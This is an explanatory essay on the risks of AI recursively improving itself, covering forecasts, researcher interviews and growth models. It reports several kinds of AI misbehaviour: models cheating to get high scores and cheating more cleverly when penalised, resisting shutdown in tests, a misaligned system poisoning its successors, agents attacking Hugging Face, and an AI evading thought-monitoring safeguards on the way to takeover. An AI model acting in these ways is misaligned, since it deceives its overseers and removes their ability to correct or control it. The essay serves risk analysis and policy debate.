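Suppose a model has learned to use shortcuts that score well even when the answers are wrong. Its developer uses it to write training examples, build tests and grade the next model's work. Some of the examples contain the same shortcuts, and the model rewards them when it grades. The next model may learn them too, while being better at finding shortcuts that people miss. This could happen by accident, but Chan and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system could deliberately "poison" the development of its successors.

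Christiano considers the starting flaw realistic. In his lectures with Wiblin, he argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Experiments are needed to determine how faithfully such habits pass from one model to the next.

There are serious reasons to doubt that flaws must accumulate. A well-aligned model might find faults in its successor that people would have missed, and that successor might do even better with the next one. People could also keep a fixed set of tests outside the system's control and refuse to use any model that failed.

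But Conitzer doubts that people can hand all alignment research over to AI. Building the AI that does this research would be the last alignment work people do, and they would have to get it right. He calls relying on such a process a "Hail Mary". Fixed tests may not solve this problem, because they cover failures that somebody thought of, and he believes several safety failures of the past two years were ones nobody had clearly anticipated.

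### A small lead becomes decisive power

Governments, companies and courts can check one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could let one of them do so. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. Rivals who expected this could attack first, so an explosion could cause a war even if it never came.

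Something similar could happen within a country. A few people with secret access to the best system might use it to manipulate officials. In the longer run, if AI does the work of soldiers and civil servants, somebody who wants to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is faster, which weakens the usual objection that technology spreads. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leader moved ten times faster and everyone else stayed four months behind, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's rate. Rivals with fast-improving systems of their own might close it sooner, and abilities that favour defence could make everyone harder to attack.

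Theft could also shorten a lead. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that leading companies' security is too weak to stop someone from stealing a very powerful model or the methods for building it. That makes permanent dominance by one company less likely, but a company also couldn't safely stop to fix a dangerous model, since a less careful rival might already have a copy.

### How much depends on self-improvement

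Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous self-improvement is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". He objects to AI improving itself without human involvement, but much of the danger could arise before AI can do that.

| Route | Without self-improvement | What faster progress adds | What a closed loop adds |
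|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities arrive before defences | Already possible | Less time to build defences | Possibly more speed |
| People can't check the work | Already a problem with complex models | Less time for each check | Nobody has followed the work from the inside |
| Flaws shape successors | Possible only where AI helps build the next model | More generations before anyone finds the flaw | The flawed system makes the main decisions |
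| A lead becomes decisive | Possible by other means | A short lead is worth more | Fewer employees who could object |

None of the four routes strictly needs a closed loop. Flaws can be inherited only if AI takes part in building AI, but AI-assisted research is enough for that. Much of this case would therefore still hold if the loop does not close soon, as Salvaggio argues, though less of it would hold if progress stays slow, as Thorstad argues.

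The table also shows how someone could overstate the risk of self-improvement by including risk that exists without it. If someone thinks the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 3% without self-improvement and 5% with it, self-improvement adds two percentage points. The other three would remain even if every company gave it up.

### Three levels of outcome

Chan and colleagues say little about what a superhuman AI would be like, a question Conitzer thinks matters a great deal. His working group at the FAR.AI meeting filled a spreadsheet with conditions for allowing RSI, ranging from repairing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He suspects the members disagreed because they were imagining different futures.

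Recursive self-improvement might fizzle out. Conitzer distinguishes three levels it might reach if it takes off. The first is a much stronger version of today's AI. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through existing connections, such as automated laboratories. Better cybersecurity would be a sensible precaution.

At the second level, AI acts widely in the physical world. It might run factories full of robots, build new factories and launch space probes. People could still follow its reasoning, even if they could not easily stop it.

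At the third, AI understands the world through concepts that people cannot grasp. Conitzer compares asking people for guidance at that point to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view about dinner or a walk, but it doesn't understand what moving to either country involves, and will understand little of it even after the move. An AI that sincerely wanted human guidance might likewise be unable to get useful answers.

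A safeguard that works at one level may be worthless at another. Secure software offers little protection against robots that AI is authorized to control, and human approval offers little if nobody can understand the proposal. Conitzer knows of nobody who has shown which level to expect or what it depends on. Until somebody does, he argues, it is impossible to assert that RSI is safe, because nobody can say what the safeguards must protect against.

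Some people doubt that the third level is possible because they think human intelligence is universal, meaning people can eventually understand anything. Conitzer is unsure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the edge of what people can grasp intuitively. Even if they are right, an explanation that takes a person ten years to understand would not help with a decision due tomorrow.

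His argument works better against a confident claim of safety than as evidence that disaster is likely, because an unknown outcome could still be good. Not knowing does make waiting more attractive, if people can use the time to find out which level to expect.

### Whether catastrophe is the default

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely result is that everybody on Earth dies. He defined superintelligence as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task.

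Soares starts from the claim that developers grow AI rather than build it piece by piece. Programmers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code. Training adjusts trillions of numbers until the model behaves as required, and nobody fully understands why the finished model behaves as it does. Soares points to an early Microsoft chatbot that threatened a reporter and to models that tried to avoid shutdown, though he admits that the shutdown tests were somewhat contrived. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he argued that very intelligent systems with such alien drives would rearrange the world to suit those drives.

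Chan and colleagues need only the possibility of such an outcome. For it to be the most likely one, several further premises have to hold once somebody builds superintelligence:

- Developers fail to give the system the aims they intended.
- The aims it has instead leave no room for human survival.
- Nobody discovers and corrects this in time.
- The system can defeat everyone who resists it, including people with other AI systems.

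If each premise has an 85% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four premises are true is 52%. At 70% each, it is 24%. Someone can therefore find every premise likely and still reject the claim that catastrophe is the default.

Soares's examples mostly support the first premise. Like the Hugging Face incident, they show that developers can't fully control what a model learns. But a system with imperfect aims might still value people, or pursue a goal it could reach without harming them. The third premise is also uncertain, because many faults have already appeared publicly in weaker systems, giving developers a chance to study them.

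Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer on the third. In their book's takeover story, which Conitzer discusses, the AI starts thinking in something like a new language, with concepts that people don't share, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts no longer recognise them. Lessons from weaker models might then fail when they matter most. This is possible, but the story illustrates the premise without showing how probable it is.

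Their argument would apply to superintelligence however people built it. RSI makes the argument more urgent, because it could bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to disprove any of the four premises.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thinks people at Anthropic understand the danger but feel compelled to race in case somebody less careful wins. He hopes companies will coordinate, and says preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

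His charge is narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure it was under. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He also said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest, although he still had equity in OpenAI.

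Giving up the equity is evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. The writer Cal Newport quotes that estimate in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and remembers hearing about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway RSI was only months away. Insiders see unreleased models, but they can still misjudge what will follow.

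Christiano gave the most detailed of these warnings in November 2026, in three public lectures in Toronto. He said there was a high risk that within three years AI would take over, so that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and people could no longer stop them. He thought the chance would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to take more care, so he hopes the real figure is much lower, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high.

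A takeover in this sense would not necessarily kill everyone, but Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He told Patel that on the current course there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and that the risk of losing control in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%.

He bases his view partly on mathematics, where he argues that AI produced more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asks what would follow if machine learning went the same way, though he accepts that it is messier and depends more on computing power. In a September statement quoted in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026), he said that full automation could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than there had been in the almost ten years since the Transformer.

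Christiano says there is no quantitative model or set of comparable events for calculating the probability of a takeover, so any number is a subjective opinion. His reasons therefore deserve more attention than his percentages. They depend heavily on the same uncertain acceleration as the forecast by Chan and colleagues, so anyone who expects bottlenecks to slow AI research has reason to estimate a lower probability.

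### What Chan and colleagues recommend

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, because outsiders may not notice when AI takes over most of the research. They say existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. New rules could require companies to report how much of the research AI does and how fast it is improving. Companies could also have to report how they divide spending between human researchers, experiments and AI researchers, which would help to estimate *r*. Governments could also require independent tests before internal use, or embedded evaluators at some companies.

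Governments should also develop ways to slow an explosion. They could allow further automation only where monitoring is adequate, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and prepare to pause particular research jobs at data centres. Some systems might have to run on networks with no outside connection. The paper also recommends research into verifying agreements between countries, so that a government doesn't have to take a rival's word that it has slowed down.

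Other preparations would be useful even if progress stayed gradual, including emergency plans and better medical defences against engineered diseases. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until their security and risk management are good enough to let them stop later. Chan and colleagues don't call for an immediate slowdown. They warn that delaying progress has drawbacks, and that a government could abuse badly designed controls to hold back every company except the one it favours.

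## Why some researchers see little danger without saying what prevents it

Thorstad, Ball and Narayanan each name something that would limit the danger of RSI, so other people can examine whether it would work. Someone can also think the risk is low without having a particular limit in mind. They might accept that AI will soon do most AI research and say only that people usually solve such problems. That view is harder to check, but it isn't necessarily unreasonable, just as it isn't unreasonable for drivers to expect a bridge to hold even though few of them could explain why.

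### What researchers told their interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, give the fullest account of what researchers think about RSI. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found seven by searching for papers on RSI and related subjects, eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

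Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions. The researchers said how they expected AI to change AI research and whether they expected an intelligence explosion. They also compared the risk with other AI risks and discussed what might reduce it and whether any "red line" should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. The interviewers often asked what evidence would change the researchers' minds.

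Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants worried that it would amplify other dangers, and in 17 that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Six people mentioned concentration of power. Participants disagreed about red lines, but almost all wanted companies to be more open about their research.

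Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. A slightly larger group, mostly academics, thought it possible but had little concern about it. So at most five people in the study saw little danger. Doubts about explosive growth were much more common, coming up in 16 interviews. At least 11 of the 20 people who called the risk severe must also have expressed such doubts, so someone can doubt that growth will be explosive and still worry about recursive self-improvement.

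Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's inability to produce ideas that change the direction of a field. In a follow-up article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counted 21 interviewees with a clear opinion on this, and 12 of them expected present trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

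The two groups also differed in how much they discussed the subject. Everyone at a leading company reported regular conversations about it at work, which their managers encouraged. Academics had often given it little thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

That remark points to the study's main weakness for judging unexplained optimism. Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about the subject or "might have thought deeply about this", and people with no interest in it had little reason to accept the invitation. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the reasons thoughtful researchers give, but they can't show how many researchers have a low estimate and no reason for it. Field also devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

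Two smaller studies covered automation and speed, and hardly touched on harm. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers what they expected over the next five years. Two expected AI to have only a modest effect on their research. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. The other four expected something in between. All eight thought engineering, such as coding and debugging, would be the first large part of their work to be automated.

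For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich and colleagues interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked each to imagine a company that replaced every employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give it 900 times as much research labour. The five thought progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, limited mainly by computing power for experiments. Their estimates ranged from three years of progress in two years to 60 years of progress in three.

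One of the five was glad that others had mentioned computing power, because an explosion driven by software alone "just sounds terrifying". This person did have a mechanism in mind, computing power, and evidence about experiments could show whether it justified the reassurance.

### What forecasters expect

Surveys that ask for probabilities make it easier to find where people disagree. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight specialists in AI or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both extra computing power and better methods. The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

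Most of that gap disappeared when the forecasters assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians were then 20.5% and 18%. But the two groups still disagreed widely about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year, the specialists' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. This disagreement remained even when they assumed that progress had become ten times faster.

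The superforecasters expected technical and physical barriers, along with human intervention, to prevent such events. Others can examine the barriers, since doubling the world's energy supply would require a great deal of construction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because putting them to use takes time when driverless cars, for example, must satisfy the regulators of one city after another. Human intervention is much vaguer. Unless the forecaster can say who would intervene and how, it is only an expectation that somebody will do something. The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so it shows where they disagree more reliably than by how much.

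The institute also runs a larger panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. These were the median expert's estimates:

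| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The estimates cover every way that AI could cause such a catastrophe, not just RSI. But the median expert would not think the danger small if RSI brought about the rapid scenario. Some panellists who doubted that a disaster would reach this size expected smaller ones to lead to protective rules first. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

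In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of the same experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone who speaks cheerfully about AI may therefore still think a catastrophe quite possible.

They may be calm partly because they expect more time. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and put the date at 2050 if so. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, without costing more than five times as much. The experts were also predicting what other panellists would believe, which may differ from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*,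 its announcement of the panel, after readers objected to how it had presented answers to a question of this type.

### Good reasons for a low estimate

People who have followed AI for decades have seen many confident predictions fail. Conitzer recalls that AI researchers got a bad reputation for overpromising before the "AI winters", periods of disappointment in the field. The field then became cautious and came to value rigorous results over predictions. People with that experience are sensible to start by giving any dramatic claim about AI a low probability.

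But a history of false alarms is weaker evidence about extinction than it appears. If an earlier prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because survivors can count both the correct predictions and the false alarms.

It is also reasonable to distrust long speculative arguments. Every extra premise is another chance to be wrong, and a clever person can argue plausibly for many false conclusions. People can reasonably decline to accept such an argument even if they can't find the mistake in it. This is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that catastrophe is the default, which depends on several uncertain premises. It is a weaker reason to discount the worry that most of Field's interviewees raised, which has only two steps: AI research speeds up, and other dangers then arrive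 with less time to prepare.

Another reason is that some researchers trust the developers. Nobody can examine every risk, and relying on people who know more is usually wise. A researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that its leaders "are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". That is somewhat reassuring, but being aware of a risk does not prevent it, and whether developers deserve trust depends on what outsiders can check.

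Trusting colleagues can also raise a researcher's estimate of the risk. A researcher may trust colleagues to prevent a disaster, or trust their judgement of how likely one is. Most researchers in Field's sample judged the risk to be severe, so someone who defers to that judgement should have a higher estimate, even while also trusting their colleagues' competence.

Finally, a person may expect developers to fix problems as they appear, as in most engineering. The same company researcher said people talk about RSI as if somebody will one day try it and suddenly succeed, but he expected the change to be "much more gradual". If he is right, many faults should appear while the systems are still weak enough for people to correct.

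This comes close to being a mechanism, because in this argument correction is what prevents harm. Correction works if a fault becomes visible early, does limited damage, and can be repaired before the next one arrives. The 17 interviewees who feared that AI would advance faster than people could adapt doubted the last condition. There is also reason to doubt the first. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. Outsiders would have fewer chances to notice faults in models kept for internal use.

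### Reasons that have little to do with the risk

People can also arrive at a low estimate for reasons that would affect them in the same way whether RSI was safe or not.

Incentives are an obvious example, but they don't all favour low estimates. An employee whose work and shares depend on rapid progress may not want to believe that the work is dangerous. One academic told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics might fear for their funding. Companies, however, gain from making their technology sound powerful to investors. Conitzer doubts that this explains the warnings, since few companies would want to advertise how much damage their product could do.

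Field adds that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Some of the split between universities and companies would therefore exist even if working at a company changed nobody's mind.

Familiarity may be another reason. People who use an AI model every day see it make silly mistakes and soon come to see it as an ordinary tool. Conitzer describes researchers who say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who seem to live as before. Perhaps they have thought about what follows and are at peace with it, or have never connected the prediction with their own lives.

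But familiarity can also raise concern. A researcher who had worked inside a leading company told Field and colleagues that people there remember that the old arguments for why progress would stop turned out to be false. None of these studies measured how familiarity changes people's estimates, so the idea that it affects them remains a plausible guess.

The least defensible reason is that a researcher has never examined the question. Even people who answer surveys may not have considered it for long. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. That is a short time to answer several difficult questions about the future, though it is a serious effort for a survey, and many of the experts had presumably thought about AI risk before.

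An employee with valuable shares may be right that the danger is small. But if the shares would have led them to that view whether or not it was true, their confidence gives nobody else a reason to agree.

### How much a failure of imagination should count

Someone who can't say what would prevent a disaster may still have one piece of evidence that the risk is small, because they have tried to imagine how RSI could cause one and failed. How far this should lower their estimate of the risk depends on how often they would fail even if the danger were real.

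Suppose they begin by giving serious danger a 20% chance. If there is no serious danger, they would fail to imagine a route to harm 90% of the time. If there is, they would still fail 60% of the time, because real dangers can be hard to foresee. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to work out the answer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

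(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.84 ≈ 14%

Out of 100 such situations, 20 would be dangerous, and the person would fail to imagine a disaster in 12 of them. The other 80 would be safe, and the person would fail to imagine a disaster in 72 of them. So 12 of the 84 failures, or about 14%, would occur where the danger is real. Failing to imagine a disaster therefore lowers the estimated risk only from 20% to 14%, which is still far from negligible.

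A better search is worth more. The next table keeps the starting estimate of 20% and changes only how the person looked.

| How the person looked | Fails if danger is real | Fails if it is not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Thought about it for a while | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| Made a thorough, expert search | 20% | 90% | 5% |

Failing to find a route to harm is evidence of low risk only if someone has looked for one. A specialist who has spent months looking, and who would probably have found a real one, can justify a much lower estimate of the risk than someone who hasn't looked, even without being able to name what prevents disaster.

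Agreement among several people can help in the same way. If three people of the second kind searched independently and all failed, the estimate would fall to about 7%. But researchers who share an employer and a culture are likely to share blind spots, and if they all overlook the same thing, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. Field's interviewees said that their colleagues mostly thought as they did.

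People who expect serious danger but can't describe how it would come about should adjust their estimates in the same way. On the figures above, an initial estimate of 60% should fall to 50%. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that he thought of rapid self-improvement as an "event horizon" and couldn't see what would lie beyond it. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but not yet a reason to expect harm in particular.

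An alarmed person may answer that they can't imagine a safeguard that would work, either. This is also evidence, but equally limited. Suppose they would fail to think of one 90% of the time if the danger is serious, and still fail 60% of the time if it isn't, because someone else may invent the safeguard. Their failure would raise an estimate of 20% to about 27%. If a person can imagine neither a route to harm nor a safeguard, and the two failures are independent, the effects cancel and the estimate stays at 20%. But the same lack of knowledge may well explain both failures, in which case neither should change their estimate much.

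The starting estimate matters more than any of these adjustments. A person who starts at 20% and one who starts at 60% will still disagree widely after both admit they have no mechanism. They need other evidence to settle the matter, such as measurements of how AI is affecting research or the record of similar predictions.

Chan and colleagues, among others, have published several possible routes to harm, so someone who has read them can't honestly say that they know of none. If they still see little danger, they must find these routes unconvincing, and can be asked which step is weakest. If they answer that experiments will slow everything down, or that people will notice faults in time, they have begun to say what would prevent the harm.

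### When such a view is justified

An airline passenger who knows nothing about engineering is right to expect a safe landing. Airliners have made a vast number of flights, investigators study the crashes and publish the causes, and regulators can ground a faulty model. If flying were very dangerous, the passenger would have heard about it. Other people know what keeps airliners safe, and the passenger has good evidence that they do.

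RSI lacks most of this. No developer is known to have closed the loop, so there is no record of closed loops ending well. Experts disagree about what would keep RSI safe, so no one else can supply the missing explanation yet. AI-assisted research does have a record, though it is short and includes the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The case for expecting the next few months of such research to pass without catastrophe is therefore stronger than the case for expecting a closed loop to be safe.

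An unexplained hunch that the risk is small may be good enough for a researcher deciding which problem to work on. But it is a poor basis for letting AI recursively improve itself, because other people would bear most of the risk and couldn't check the hunch.

A researcher who doesn't say what prevents the danger can still say what would change their mind. Field and colleagues found discussion of such milestones or evidence in 22 of the 25 interviews. One researcher would have taken notice if an AI trained a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) with very little human help, even unreliably. A PhD student wanted to see an AI propose a new kind of training and verify that it works on a model of about 30 billion parameters. Another researcher mentioned AI that achieves things in ways people couldn't follow even if it tried its best to explain them.

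Researchers who can't explain why they see little danger can still make their belief open to correction by committing to a milestone that would change their minds. If AI reaches the milestone and a researcher then chooses a harder one, their low estimate of the risk probably never depended on the evidence.

### The forecasting record

AI researchers have often been too optimistic about their field, and the AI winters led many of them to expect less. A sceptic can fairly cite both this history and the failure of more recent predictions of runaway self-improvement, such as the one from 2023 that Newport remembers.

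In the last few years, however, many forecasters have made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

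GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in the set, while experts had forecast the equivalent of about two for 2026. A reader replied that this was less impressive than it seemed, because the set was so small and the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, three different ones in total. The small set does make the result noisy, but the experts' forecast was still too low. The institute had found similar underestimates on three older tests.

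Something similar happened with METR's time horizon. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long the horizon would be at the end of the year if AI had to succeed 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

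The answers that Owen collected in 2024 have also dated quickly. One prediction, which he classed as "extremely optimistic", was that agents would carry out experiments from plain-language instructions within five years. Claude agents were doing this at Anthropic less than two years later. One of the eight respondents thought productivity could rise by 20–50% at most. This prediction is harder to judge, because AI can write most of a company's code without raising the company's productivity to the same degree.

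Having a mechanism doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, because they seemed poor at producing new insights near the limits of human knowledge. He withdrew the claim a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), since models were by then solving important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the subject, but AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting competition at the time.

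People who worry about AI have made the same kind of error. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR later estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range begins about where Greenblatt's ends, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but his central expectation still looks too low. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that progress is now several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence during 2027.

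Conitzer concludes that intelligence keeps turning out to be different from what researchers imagined. Before deep learning, methods usually worked worse than researchers hoped, and recently some have worked much better. The recent underestimates are more relevant to predicting present systems, and they count heavily against a low estimate of the risk that depends on AI failing to become good at research.

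They are much weaker evidence against someone who expects AI to improve quickly and people to cope. Nearly all of these forecasts concerned what AI can do, and being wrong about a programming test doesn't show that a person is wrong about disasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to estimate the long-term risks facing humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' answers to 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and finds that they did about equally well overall. Their results so far therefore give no reason to trust a specialist who puts the chance of an extreme event at 18% over a superforecaster who puts it below 0.5%.

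## Whether automated research would keep speeding up

Once AI does AI research, better AI adds research labour, which speeds progress up, but the easy improvements run out, which slows it down. Chan and colleagues used a standard economic model of these two effects to calculate that research could be ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. That result depends on a few numbers, and modest changes to them can change it from explosive growth to a slowdown.

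### The basic model

In the model that Chan and colleagues use, *A* is the quality of a company's software, which here means its efficiency: when *A* doubles, the company can get the same results from half the computing power. With research labour written as *L*, the model is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ measures the returns to added labour, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to *A* every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

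While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does it, *L* depends on the software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what happens when *L* grows in proportion to *A* on fixed hardware:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^λ × *A*^(1−β) = *A*^(λ+1−β)

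Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which rises with every improvement if λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Each doubling of *A* makes research 2^λ times as productive, but the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work.

Suppose β is 1, so that each doubling takes twice the work of the one before. If λ is 1.2, research becomes 2.3 times as productive with every doubling, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If λ is 0.8, research becomes only 1.74 times as productive, so each doubling takes 15% longer.

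| Doubling of software quality | Months if λ = 1.2 | Months if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 41.8 |
| All ten together | 70 | 242 |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first couple of years. Even in the slowing case, software would become about 1,000 times better in 20 years, after ten doublings. The accelerating case would get that far in less than six years. Research in the accelerating case would still need about seven years to reach ten times its initial speed, which is less sudden than the word "explosion" suggests. Chan and colleagues reach that speed in 17 months because they assume an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and a larger gap between λ and β.

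Ord takes λ to be at most 1, since doubling a team would normally less than double what it achieves. The accelerating case is still possible, because the pattern of doublings depends only on the difference between λ and β. For example, λ = 1 and β = 0.8 would produce the same column of figures. But an estimate above 1, such as the average of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, may partly reflect the growth in computing power over the same period.

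Ord points out that the model also leaves out gains in intelligence. It describes an explosion of efficiency, in which a company gets more and more copies of an AI that is as good at research as a person. Since developers could also make the AI cleverer, he thinks the model may understate what could happen.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency gives AI more research input from each unit of computing power, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A company could then run a million copies of an excellent AI programmer and still have to wait for a few people to choose the experiments. The model in the last table applies only once AI can do all the tasks.

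### Why the accelerating case has to end

If each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 93 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real process would do this. The software might approach the best that is possible on existing chips, or run out of data about skills that nobody has written down. But the ceiling may be far away, and if software improved a millionfold before levelling off, it would look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

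Ord's own contribution is to account for the time each round of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In the equation above, every improvement helps with the next one instantly. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can work on its successor.

For example, suppose that *A* starts at 1 and each generation adds *A*² to it. The resulting sequence, 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, grows extremely fast, but if each generation takes a year, *A* is still finite at the end of every year. In the continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², *A* reaches infinity after one year. Ord proves that reaching infinity in a finite time requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero, however much each generation improves on the last.

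Some generations are already short. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but instructions are only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Designing a better initial training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the generations, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the generations can't get much shorter, and finally level off.

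Automated research could still be dangerous even if it didn't keep speeding up. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the earlier pace.

### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop it

The argument so far includes only the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but they also need it to test their ideas. If a company's stock of chips for experiments stays the same while its research workforce grows a thousandfold, most of the new researchers may have little to do but wait for chips.

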